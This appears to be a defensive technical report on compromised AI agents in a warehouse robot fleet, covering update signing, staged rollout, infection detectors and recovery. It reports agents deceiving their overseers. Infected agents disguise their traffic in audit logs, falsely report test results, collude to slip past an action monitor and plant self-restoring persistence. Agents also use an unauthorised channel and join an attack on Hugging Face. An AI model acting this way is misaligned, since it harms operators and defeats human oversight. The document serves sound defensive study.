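Agents sometimes find ways to communicate that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood into OpenAI agents that shared an unauthorised message board. The board had about 1,200 participants, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It is still unclear how the agents first found the board.

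### Mixed software and a worm that adapts

Running different software on different machines also makes failures independent. An attack on one Unitree model could work on others because they shared code. If half of the 200 robots ran one program and half ran another, an attack on a flaw in the first program would reach only 100 robots.

Software diversity can also increase the expected damage. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that the benefit depends largely on how secure the alternatives are. Suppose a fleet of 200 robots runs a program with a 1% chance of a breach that compromises every robot running it, and the alternative program has a 5% chance. Moving half the fleet to the alternative raises the expected loss from two robots to six.

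Diversity has worked partly because ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks. Guan and colleagues built a research worm that instead uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 Linux computers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). It also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, by reading published advice about them.

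The worm runs an openly available model on the computers it has captured, so no AI company can switch it off. In October 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had warned that small AI models could copy themselves to devices such as televisions and household appliances (*"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*).

The worm could spread more easily in the experiment than it could in a well-run company, because every machine had at least one planted flaw, none had antivirus software, and every machine could reach every other. The result therefore shows that mixed software doesn't stop an adaptive worm when all the machines are vulnerable, but not how well the worm would spread if most of them were secure.

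Mixed software may still slow an attack. The worm had to study each machine, and 56% of its attempts to take one over failed, often because the model wrote faulty code. It needed about five days to reach half the network, though Guan and colleagues expect better models to shorten that time. The delay helps only if staff use it to clean up infections. In the SIS model with five contacts, halving the infection success rate from 63% to 31.5% lowers the lasting infected share from 96% to 95% at a 5% cleanup rate, but from 51% to 27% at a 50% cleanup rate.

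Segmentation should hold up better, because a worm can't attack a machine it can't reach, however well it adapts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also concludes that segmentation, patching and isolating infected machines would still block this worm's paths. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments, but they haven't published a test of the worm on a network divided this way.

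## Protecting the update path

Dividing a fleet into segments limits how many robots a corrupted update can reach, but every robot in the affected segment still installs it. In the warehouse, the maintenance agent holds the only key needed to approve an update. Safer designs split approval among several keys and keep the most important ones away from the agent.

### The Update Framework

Around August 2008, an attacker broke into a system that the Linux company Red Hat used to sign software. The attacker signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Red Hat believed the signing key had not been stolen, because extracting it required physical access to special hardware. But the signatures were valid, and the company had no secure way to make its customers' machines reject them.

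*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats an attacker who can get any file signed as equivalent to one who has stolen the key. Storing the warehouse's key in a tamper-proof chip would therefore achieve little if the maintenance agent could still use the chip to sign anything.

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design that software makers can build into their own update systems. It divides responsibility for certifying an update among four roles, each with its own keys.

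| Role | What it signs | What an attacker could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for every role | Replace all the other keys and send malicious updates |
| Targets | The list of approved files, with their sizes and fingerprints | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of those lists | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Hold back new updates for a limited time |

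To install a malicious file without the root keys, an attacker needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys and a way to answer the devices' requests for updates. The snapshot and timestamp keys are often online, meaning that a program on a server uses them automatically, so a break-in there may expose both and leave the targets keys as the main obstacle. The Update Framework's specification therefore forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install. The warehouse breaks this rule because its agent signs updates by itself.

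The targets role can also give someone authority over only some of the files. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI, which then had more than 8,000 libraries. Each developer's key worked only for that developer's own libraries. In the warehouse, a key for battery software would not work for signing braking settings.

Version numbers stop an attacker from replaying an old update that still has a valid signature, because a robot rejects anything older than what it has already seen. An attacker who has stolen the right keys could abuse this rule by publishing version 1,000,000, which would make every later genuine update look old. TUF devices therefore delete their stored timestamp and snapshot records when the operator replaces the keys that sign them.

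Expiry dates help a robot detect withheld updates. If an attacker keeps sending it last week's timestamp statement, the robot sees that the statement has expired and reports a problem. The robot still lacks the missing update, but it doesn't wrongly conclude that it is up to date. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp statement expire quickly, such as after one or two days where servers copy files daily, while the root list might last several years. The robot also needs a trustworthy clock, since an attacker who can set the clock back can make an old statement look current.

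### How many keys an attacker has to steal

Each role can require several signatures, so that one stolen key isn't enough. The number required is called the threshold. Suppose each key has an independent 5% chance of theft. If one key is enough to sign, the attacker succeeds with a probability of 5%. If any two of three keys are required, the attacker must steal exactly two or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

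A higher threshold also makes the owner more likely to get locked out. The table includes a separate 5% chance that the owner loses any given key, for example because a hardware token breaks.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the owner can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key, no spare | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

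Requiring two of two keys gives good protection against theft, but losing either key stops all updates. With two of three, the owner can lose one key and use the others to replace it.

These figures assume that the keys are stored separately. If one machine holds two or all three of the keys and has a 5% chance of being breached, the chance of a forged update returns to 5%. Separate machines don't help much either if one administrator can log in to all of them. If the attacker has a 5% chance of taking over the administrator's account, as well as a 5% chance of stealing each key separately, the chance of a forged update is 5.7%, which is worse than with a single key. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too many keys to manage is likely to store them together.

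The signers' judgment has to be independent too. Three copies of one language model could all accept the same false fault report, even if each held its key on a separate machine. Three engineers who approve whatever the agent recommends would provide little more protection.

### Uptane's two repositories

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the engine, brakes and door locks. Different cars need different combinations of software, so the manufacturer wants a program to choose the right files for each car. That program needs an online key, which an attacker could use to send malware to every car. With offline keys, a person would have to sign each choice. Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos (2018), in *Uptane*, describe a system based on TUF that avoids this dilemma by using two repositories:

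- The image repository holds every approved file. The manufacturer or its suppliers sign the list of files with offline keys.
- The director repository checks what is installed in a particular car and signs instructions about what to install next. It uses online keys.

The car's main update computer installs a file only if both repositories give the same size and fingerprint for it, so an attacker who controls only the director repository can't introduce a new file. The attacker could still choose genuine files that don't work together, but suppliers can reduce this risk by listing which files are incompatible.

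The main computer passes files on to the car's other units, some of which are too weak to repeat all the checks and check only the director's signature. If an attacker controls both the director and the main computer, these weaker units may install malware, while units that check both repositories still reject it. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore recommend the full check for any unit that affects safety. Uptane's current standard requires it for the main computer and recommends it for the others.

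The original design, *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016), also has each unit sign a report of what it has installed. The director can then detect if an attacker has blocked some updates and let others through. Because car computers often lack reliable clocks, a separate server sends them the time.

That last feature has a weakness. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, used automated proof tools to test the design against attackers with different powers, focusing on units that make only the smaller check. They found six new vulnerabilities. In one, the attacker blocks the messages that carry the time and keeps sending old update information, which then never appears to expire. The standard doesn't clearly require the unit to stop when this happens. Uptane's standards body accepted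 the findings and suggested changes, but the latest release Uptane lists is version 2.1.0, which its *Changelog* (2023) dates to before the analysis.

The two-repository design suits the warehouse. The maintenance agent could act as the director and choose an approved file for each robot, while engineers kept the offline keys for the image repository. A compromised agent could then send a robot the wrong approved file or no file at all, but it couldn't get a robot to accept a new file that set the braking distance to one metre. This works only if settings go through the same process as programs. If the agent can write settings directly to the robots, an attacker can use it to change the braking distance without a new file.

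Uptane isn't designed to detect malware that was already in a file when the engineers signed it. Its standard leaves attacks on the build system to other tools.

### Build records, repeated builds and public logs

The SLSA project defines security levels for software production. Its *Build* track grades provenance records, which describe how a build system made a file. Level 1 requires a record, which mainly helps to catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build system to sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a build system with stronger defences against tampering during the build.

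A valid provenance record can prove which build system made a file, provided the attacker hasn't taken over the system that signs the records, but it can't prove that the file is safe. SLSA (2026) reports that the provenance of the malicious TanStack packages named the correct repository and release process. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar attack on Red Hat in June 2026. The attacker used an employee's GitHub account to add code outside the projects' normal history, where nobody reviewed it. Red Hat's genuine build process then produced at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance.

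The record could still have been useful in the Red Hat case if someone had checked it against a stricter rule. For example, a repository could accept a build only if its source came from the project's main branch and two people had reviewed that source. SLSA version 1.2 added separate levels for how source code is handled, which the build levels don't cover.

Reproducible builds let developers check whether a finished file came from the published source. Several people build the same source on separate machines and compare the results, which should match exactly. A match would be strong evidence against the kind of attack used on SolarWinds, where one build system secretly swapped a source file. It wouldn't reveal a harmful instruction in the source or a malicious package that every builder had downloaded. Developers have to remove harmless differences, such as build times, before the comparison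 is useful.

A maintenance agent that uses a language model may give different answers to the same request, so the operator can't check its work by asking it to write the braking settings again. A person has to review what the model wrote and treat it as source. Only the later steps, in which ordinary programs turn that source into an update, can be repeated and their results compared.

Each time somebody signs a release, a public signing log adds an entry that anyone can read. The log combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final fingerprint. In a log of about a million entries, a robot needs only about 20 fingerprints to check that a particular release is included.

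If robots refuse updates that aren't in a public log, an attacker with a stolen key has to leave a public record of the malicious release. The company that owns the key can then spot a release it didn't make. Outsiders can also compare copies of the log to see whether its operator is showing different histories to different people. But the log doesn't block malicious releases, and it helps only if someone is watching it. Even then, the robots might install a bad update within minutes, before anyone notices it.

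*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues) combines public release records with repeated builds and signatures from a group, so no single machine can approve a release. This makes it much harder to change a release secretly, but a harmful change that every reviewer missed would still pass.

### The CrowdStrike outage and staged rollout

A faulty update sent in good faith can do as much damage as a malicious one. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. According to the company's analysis, new detection rules in the file referred to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing input and crashed Windows. The tool that checked the file was also faulty and had approved it.

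CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many kept crashing before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but this type of data file went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for these files too.

In a staged rollout, the operator updates a few machines and checks them before updating more. Suppose the warehouse updates 2 robots on Monday, another 18 on Tuesday, and the other 180 on Thursday. An update that immediately disables any robot that receives it would stop 2 robots instead of 200.

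Less obvious faults are harder to catch. If a fault has a 5% chance of showing up in each test robot, the chance that it appears in at least one is only 9.75% for the first 2 robots and 64% for all 20. That leaves a 36% chance that it reaches the whole fleet. The test robots also have to do representative work. A bad braking setting might look harmless on robots that carry empty shelves, so some should carry heavy ones.

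An attacker can also delay the harmful behaviour. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks, much longer than this three-day rollout. A corrupted update could behave normally until a certain date and then affect all 200 robots at once. Engineers can test for a date trigger by moving a test robot's clock forward, but the trigger might be a heavy load or a particular aisle. Keeping some robots on the old version for a month would at least leave part of the fleet working.

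A compromised maintenance agent could defeat the test more directly by choosing idle robots for the early stages or falsely reporting that the robots had passed. A separate program should therefore choose the robots and measure their braking, preferably with a sensor that the new software doesn't control.

Staging also delays urgent repairs. In this schedule, 198 robots wait one day and 180 of them wait another two, which adds up to 558 robot-days without the fix. If there is a 1% chance that the repair is faulty and disables every robot that receives it, immediate release would disable an average of 2 robots. Staging reduces that average to 0.02, assuming the fault is obvious at once. This reduction of 1.98 robots justifies the delay only if each unrepaired robot has less than about a 0.35% chance per day of being hacked.

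If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, the daily risk could be much higher. The operator could then shorten each stage to an hour. This would leave fewer than 16 robot-days of exposure and still catch an immediate crash like the one CrowdStrike's update caused.

### Limits on the maintenance agent

In the safest arrangement, different parties propose, approve and install each update. In the warehouse, the maintenance agent reads a fault report and proposes a new braking distance. Two of three engineers have to sign the change after looking at the original evidence. A deployment program, which doesn't use a language model, then installs the signed file in stages. An attacker who controls the agent can still propose a bad change, but it will be installed only if two engineers miss the problem and sign it.

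The separation also has to cover the tools around these steps. If the agent can edit the deployment program, add an engineer's account or change the robots' list of trusted keys, it can give itself the authority it lacks. Routine work could go faster if, for example, engineers approved a range of safe settings in advance and let the agent choose within it. They would then have to trust the agent with any choice in that range.

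Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a copied password or token. For example, the deployment program might receive a token that lasts 15 minutes and works only for one approved file and two named robots. The token would be useless to a thief who copied it the next day, but an attacker running code on the same machine could take a fresh one from memory, as the TanStack attacker did. The system that issues tokens should therefore check for a signed approval each time, so that an attacker who steals a fresh token can install only an approved file.

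Each robot also needs a working version to return to if an update fails. The original Uptane paper recommends having enough storage to keep the previous version while a new one arrives. Many devices have two storage areas and alternate between them, so that a small start-up program can switch back if the new software doesn't run.

Two areas may not be enough to protect the robot from an attacker. The first corrupted update replaces the older copy and leaves one good version. If that update seems to work normally, a second corrupted update replaces the good version too, leaving the robot with no clean copy. A third copy, which neither the maintenance agent nor the robot's everyday software can change, would survive both updates.

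This fallback must sometimes change because an old version may contain a vulnerability that attackers already know. Engineers could update it a few times a year with a separate offline key. They also need an exception to the rule against installing older versions. For a planned return, they can sign the old content again under a higher version number. In an emergency, the start-up program can load the protected copy with most network connections turned off.

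### Legal duties in vehicles and other connected products

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. The EU has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must protect updates against tampering, record which software versions affect a vehicle's approval, and check that an update is compatible before releasing it. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle has enough power to finish the update, and must prevent anyone from driving during the update if that would be unsafe.

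The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to warehouse robots, since they aren't road vehicles. It covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, but excludes vehicles already covered by the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a security flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, including any that could put malicious code into users' products. A robot maker that discovered a corrupted update on its servers would probably have to report it.

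Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to distribute security updates securely and without delay, normally free of charge. They must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Where technically feasible, they must provide security updates separately from new features, which would make urgent repairs smaller and easier to review.

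Under the act, security updates should generally be automatic, and users should be able to turn them off. Its preamble exempts industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations, so a warehouse could still control when updates are installed.

Neither law specifically requires signature thresholds, two repositories or staged rollouts. The Cyber Resilience Act puts its main duties on manufacturers, so a company that only uses the robots has no general duty under the Act to restrict its own maintenance agent.

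## Detecting, isolating and restoring compromised agents

Separate keys and staged releases make a corrupted update less likely, but two engineers may still approve one by mistake. The warehouse staff then have to notice the problem, decide which machines to distrust, and restore the fleet to a state they can trust.

### Signs that an agent is compromised

An unexpected file change is the clearest sign that an agent has been compromised. The operator can keep a fingerprint of every approved program, settings file and instruction file, and compare these with the files on each robot. A separate program should read the files, because a compromised robot could report the fingerprints that the operator expects. The comparison works less well for an agent's memory, which changes daily in normal use, and it can't detect a harmful file that the engineers approved.

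Independent sensors can catch a corrupted update that makes all 200 robots brake equally late. A ceiling camera, for example, can measure how far from an obstacle each robot starts to brake. Comparing the robots with one another wouldn't reveal the fault, because they all brake at the same distance.

Messages can also reveal an infection, for example when a robot that normally reports its position starts asking neighbours to change their settings. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that their mind viruses often contained the same words, such as "resonance", "nodes" and "echoes", whatever idea they carried. These words are a weak clue, because a text can spread without them. One infected agent wrote in its memory file that its extra traffic appeared in the audit logs as "Routine System-Level Maintenance", an explanation that would sound plausible for a compromised maintenance agent.

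The order in which robots' behaviour changes helps staff find the source. If robot 17 changes on Monday and three of its five neighbours change on Tuesday, the infection is probably passing between robots. If all 200 change within minutes of an update, staff should check the maintenance agent first. They need to watch files and messages as well as behaviour, because some infected agents pass an attack on without carrying it out.

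### Attackers and the agents they infect

In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that uses the links between agents in a similar way. It distinguishes attack agents, which the attacker controls from the start, from infected agents, which first answer correctly and then switch to the attacker's answer after talking to others. Earlier defences usually sorted agents into good and bad, and several looked only for the original attackers.

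Removing only the attack agents leaves infected agents free to repeat what they have picked up. Zhou and colleagues let attack agents act for one round, then defended the system against either the attack agents alone or both attack and infected agents. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks with the first defence than with the second. These figures are probably percentage points, since the paper also describes the difference between 18.0% and 6.1% as "over 11%".

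The detector, INFA-Guard, repeats four steps:

1. It converts each agent's replies and messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. For each agent, it combines the latest reply, the change since the previous round and the average so far. A sudden change may mean that somebody has just persuaded the agent.
3. A graph neural network, a program that learns from items and the links between them, adds the same information about the agent's neighbours. It then estimates two probabilities, that the agent is an attacker and that it is infected.
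4. It corrects these estimates using the layout of the network.

The correction relies on the fact that an infection passed by message has to come from a neighbour, so every infected agent should have an attacker or another infected agent next to it. When INFA-Guard finds an infected agent with no such neighbour, it treats the finding as a false alarm if the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its score has not clearly risen. Otherwise, it assumes that it has missed a compromised neighbour and flags the most suspicious one.

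INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including its model, role, memory and tools. The links between agents stay in place, so the rest of the team can keep working. It leaves infected agents running but has a language model rewrite their replies, in the expectation that they will recover once honest messages dominate again. Copying suits a team of similar agents, but the warehouse has only one maintenance agent, so there is no healthy equivalent to copy.

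### How well INFA-Guard works

Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with six other defences. G-Safeguard also looks for suspicious agents in the network, but cuts their links. AgentSafe restricts who can see which data. Two versions of AgentXposed question agents about their intentions and either redirect or expel the suspects. Challenger has agents question one another's answers, and Inspector adds a separate reviewer that corrects their messages.

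The table gives the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds in networks with randomly placed links. "Best rival" is whichever of the six rivals did best on that test.

| Attack and test | Agents' model | No defence | Best rival | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
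| Prompt injection, general knowledge | GPT-4o-mini | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Prompt injection, school mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Tool attack | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 12.0% | 2.1% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Memory attack | GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

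INFA-Guard cut the rate by an average of 33 percentage points compared with no defence and 4.5 points compared with the best alternative. AgentSafe performed better against tool attacks with Qwen3. The detector also worked without retraining in teams of 50 agents, where 9.2% of agents behaved wrongly after three rounds, compared with 17.3% without a defence. It added less than 10% to the text that the language models had to process.

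Some of the improvement may come from the rewriting step. The guard model, GPT-4o, was told to give the correct answer while removing harmful content, and it is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents whose replies it rewrote. A strong model can correct a quiz answer using what it learned in training, but training doesn't provide current local facts, such as whether aisle 12 is blocked. The rival defences had access to the same guard model, so comparing against them is fairer than comparing against no defence.

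INFA-Guard also needs labelled examples of attacks to train on and at least one round of conversation before it can detect anything. One round is too late for a corrupted update that reaches 200 robots at once. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) tests a defence that removes infectious inputs before the agents interact. At most 5.47% of agents ever became infected with this defence, while the share often approached 100% with an earlier one called Cowpox.

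An infection may also travel through stored files, which INFA-Guard doesn't track. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes a defence that runs checks when agents write to memory, read from it or reuse another agent's notes. Its comparison included only a partial version of INFA-Guard, so it doesn't establish which defence is better overall. An operator would probably want both kinds of check.

### Why most alarms may be false

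Suppose that one of the 200 robots is compromised, and that a detector catches 95% of compromised robots but wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. On average, it flags 0.95 compromised robots and 199 × 0.02 = 3.98 healthy ones. That makes about five flags, of which only about one in five is correct:

0.95 / (0.95 + 3.98) = 19%

False alarms outnumber correct ones because far more robots are healthy than compromised. On most days no robot is compromised, so every flag is false. If the detector runs once a day and one robot is compromised on one day in 100, staff receive about 420 false flags for every correct one. After a few weeks, they may stop checking the flags closely. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of multi-agent systems.

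A second test helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose staff check each flagged robot with the ceiling camera, which has the same error rates as the detector but makes independent mistakes. On the day with one compromised robot, the two tests together flag an average of 0.90 compromised robots and 0.08 healthy ones, so 92% of the remaining flags are correct. But the chance of missing the compromised robot rises from 5% to nearly 10%. If both tests relied on the robot's own reports, the second would add little.

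Neighbours can also provide evidence, as they do in INFA-Guard. Suppose staff act only when a flagged robot has at least one flagged neighbour among its five. A healthy robot surrounded by healthy ones has a flagged neighbour by chance in 9.6% of cases, so false alarms fall from about four to 0.4. A compromised robot that has infected two neighbours still gets caught about 95% of the time. But the rule misses about nine in ten compromised robots that haven't infected any others yet. It also fails if something harmless, such as dust in one aisle, sets off false alarms in several neighbours at once.

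As an outbreak grows, a larger share of the detector's flags are correct, but the staff also have more compromised robots to deal with. With 20 compromised robots, the detector correctly flags 19 and wrongly flags 3.6 on average, so 84% of its flags are correct.

The first response to a flag should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. The operator could quarantine the robot, so that it stops work and can communicate only with an inspection machine. Quarantining five robots for an hour reduces the warehouse's capacity by 2.5% during that hour. Wiping all five would take longer and destroy evidence. A false alarm about the maintenance agent is more disruptive because it stops urgent repairs for the whole fleet, but a missed alarm is also much worse because of the agent's reach.

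Robots shouldn't decide which of their teammates to isolate. In one of the Mind Viruses experiments, infected agents labelled an uninfected teammate a "Hostile Artifact" and planned to lock it out of the project. If a majority vote controlled quarantine, a compromised majority could isolate the healthy robots.

### The cost of suspicious agents

Agents that distrust unusual requests are harder to attack but may also be less cooperative. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues made an early measurement of this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025). They simulated a laboratory in which agents worked toward shared objectives. An attacker compromised one agent and used it to pass malicious instructions to the others.

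The researchers tried giving the agents general safety instructions and what they called vaccines. A vaccine is a false memory, planted in advance, of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. This gives the agent an example to follow as well as a rule. Both kinds of defence made agents less likely to spread or carry out the malicious instructions, but also tended to make them less able to collaborate. In the warehouse, a maintenance agent that remembers refusing a strange request to change the brakes might also refuse an engineer's genuine emergency request.

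Vaccines also need protection. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) warns that compromised agents could distribute malicious ones. If robots accept new memories from a maintenance agent as a defence, an attacker who controls that agent can plant instructions the same way.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) examines the same trade-off with newer models, although it doesn't repeat the vaccine experiment. In its tests, teams of agents repaired real software while one compromised member tried to insert security flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, and a weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, checked each action before it took effect. This monitor cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 12%.

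The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying again, so they completed about as many tasks as before. Making the monitor less sensitive eliminated the false alarms but raised the attack's success rate to 30%. A coding agent can retry a blocked action, but a robot that needs to stop for a pedestrian can't, so a monitor of this kind should check changes to the braking settings and never block the braking itself.

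Another defence in the study had a separate model summarise the agents' tool outputs to remove hidden instructions. The summaries also left out useful detail. The teams solved 9.2 percentage points fewer problems, and the compromised agent still succeeded 48% of the time.

Without a defence, two agents working together succeeded 30% of the time. Neither the monitor nor a version of it that remembered earlier actions reduced that rate. Each agent's actions looked harmless on their own. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks, and they expect an attacker who adapted to the defences to do better.

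Limiting what agents share can also make them perform worse. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports that, in tests with GPT-4o, shared memory raised performance on harmless tasks from 81.0% to 97.6% in teams where every agent could contact every other. But in star-shaped teams that received requests for malware, it raised the rate of harmful results from 17.5% to 23.8%. An operator who removes shared memory to slow an infection may therefore lose much of the benefit of having a team.

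### Stopping robots safely before isolation

Cutting a software agent's connection usually stops it from affecting anything else, but a robot can keep moving after it loses its connection, and it no longer receives its neighbours' reports of blocked aisles. Stopping immediately isn't always safe either. The robot may be on a ramp, in front of a fire exit or in another robot's path, and a drone has to land first.

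The operator should choose a safe state for each kind of robot in advance. For the warehouse robots, that might mean driving slowly to an empty bay, lowering the shelf and switching off the motors. People should leave the area first.

Late braking makes it harder to stop a robot safely, but slowing the robot down helps. Suppose a robot needs two metres to stop from full speed, and the corrupted setting makes it start braking one metre from an obstacle. At half speed it needs a quarter of the distance, or half a metre, so it can stop in time. The speed limit has to come from a safety controller that ordinary updates can't change. If a robot exceeds the limit, the controller should cut power to the motors and apply a mechanical brake, and staff can move the robot later.

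### The order of recovery

Once the robots are safe, staff can work through six steps:

1. Stop all updates, including scheduled ones, and switch off the maintenance agent's access to the repository and the robots.
2. Cut the links between suspect machines and the rest of the network.
3. Revoke every key, password and token that a compromised machine could have read or used, and create new ones on a clean computer.
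4. Restore programs and settings from a source that the attacker could not have changed, such as a protected fallback copy.
5. Check everything that an agent might later treat as an instruction, including its memory, job lists, skill packages and shared documents.
6. Close the original entry point, then reconnect the machines in stages.

Stopping updates comes first because the maintenance agent can corrupt robots faster than staff can repair them. Staff should wait until the links are down to issue new credentials, or a compromised machine may steal those too. The robots also have to stop accepting the old signing key, or an attacker who copied it can sign another harmful update after the recovery.

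Some package worms complicate the second and third steps because they may erase files in response. Staff can reduce this risk on an ordinary computer by switching it off and using a clean machine to copy its storage before they revoke anything. The copy also preserves evidence of how the attacker got in.

A recent backup isn't necessarily a trusted source. The SolarWinds attackers were in the company's network for almost two years before anyone found evidence of the campaign, so a backup from the previous month could have contained their changes. If staff don't know when an attack began, they should rebuild the software from reviewed source code and compare the result with the backup.

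If the infection came from a supplier's agent or skill package, the link to that supplier should stay closed until the supplier has cleaned its systems and replaced its credentials.

### How a missed carrier reinfects the fleet

Suppose an infection has reached 40 robots and staff restore only those the detector flags. If the detector has a 95% chance of catching each infected robot, it misses two on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If the restored robots still have the same vulnerability, the missed ones can infect them again as soon as the network reopens. Under the earlier assumptions of five contacts per round and a 63% success rate, two missed robots would infect about six others in the first round.

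Staff should therefore restore all 200 robots, whether or not the detector flagged them. If each robot takes half an hour, four people need 25 hours. That is a long closure, but if a partial recovery failed, the warehouse would have to close again. If the infection can't spread between segments, staff could restore one 20-robot segment at a time and reopen each as they finish it.

The missed carrier may be stored data rather than a robot. The note that the hostile fault report left in the maintenance agent's memory could undo the whole recovery at the next update, and so could a shared document or an old file in the repository.

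Deleting the suspicious text may not be enough. One infected agent in the Mind Viruses experiments recorded that it had created a "self-healing" program to monitor its manifesto and a start-up file. If such a program works, it can restore what staff delete. Rebuilding the agent from a clean copy is safer than searching for each harmful file. Engineers can then restore useful notes to its memory one at a time, after checking the source of each.

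The first group of restored robots should work on a network with no unrestored machines. Staff can then reconnect the rest in the stages used for a new update, while the ceiling camera measures their braking. A few days without incident don't prove that the fleet is clean, because harmful code may still be dormant. The maintenance agent should return last. At first, it should only read fault reports and propose repairs, and engineers should sign every update.
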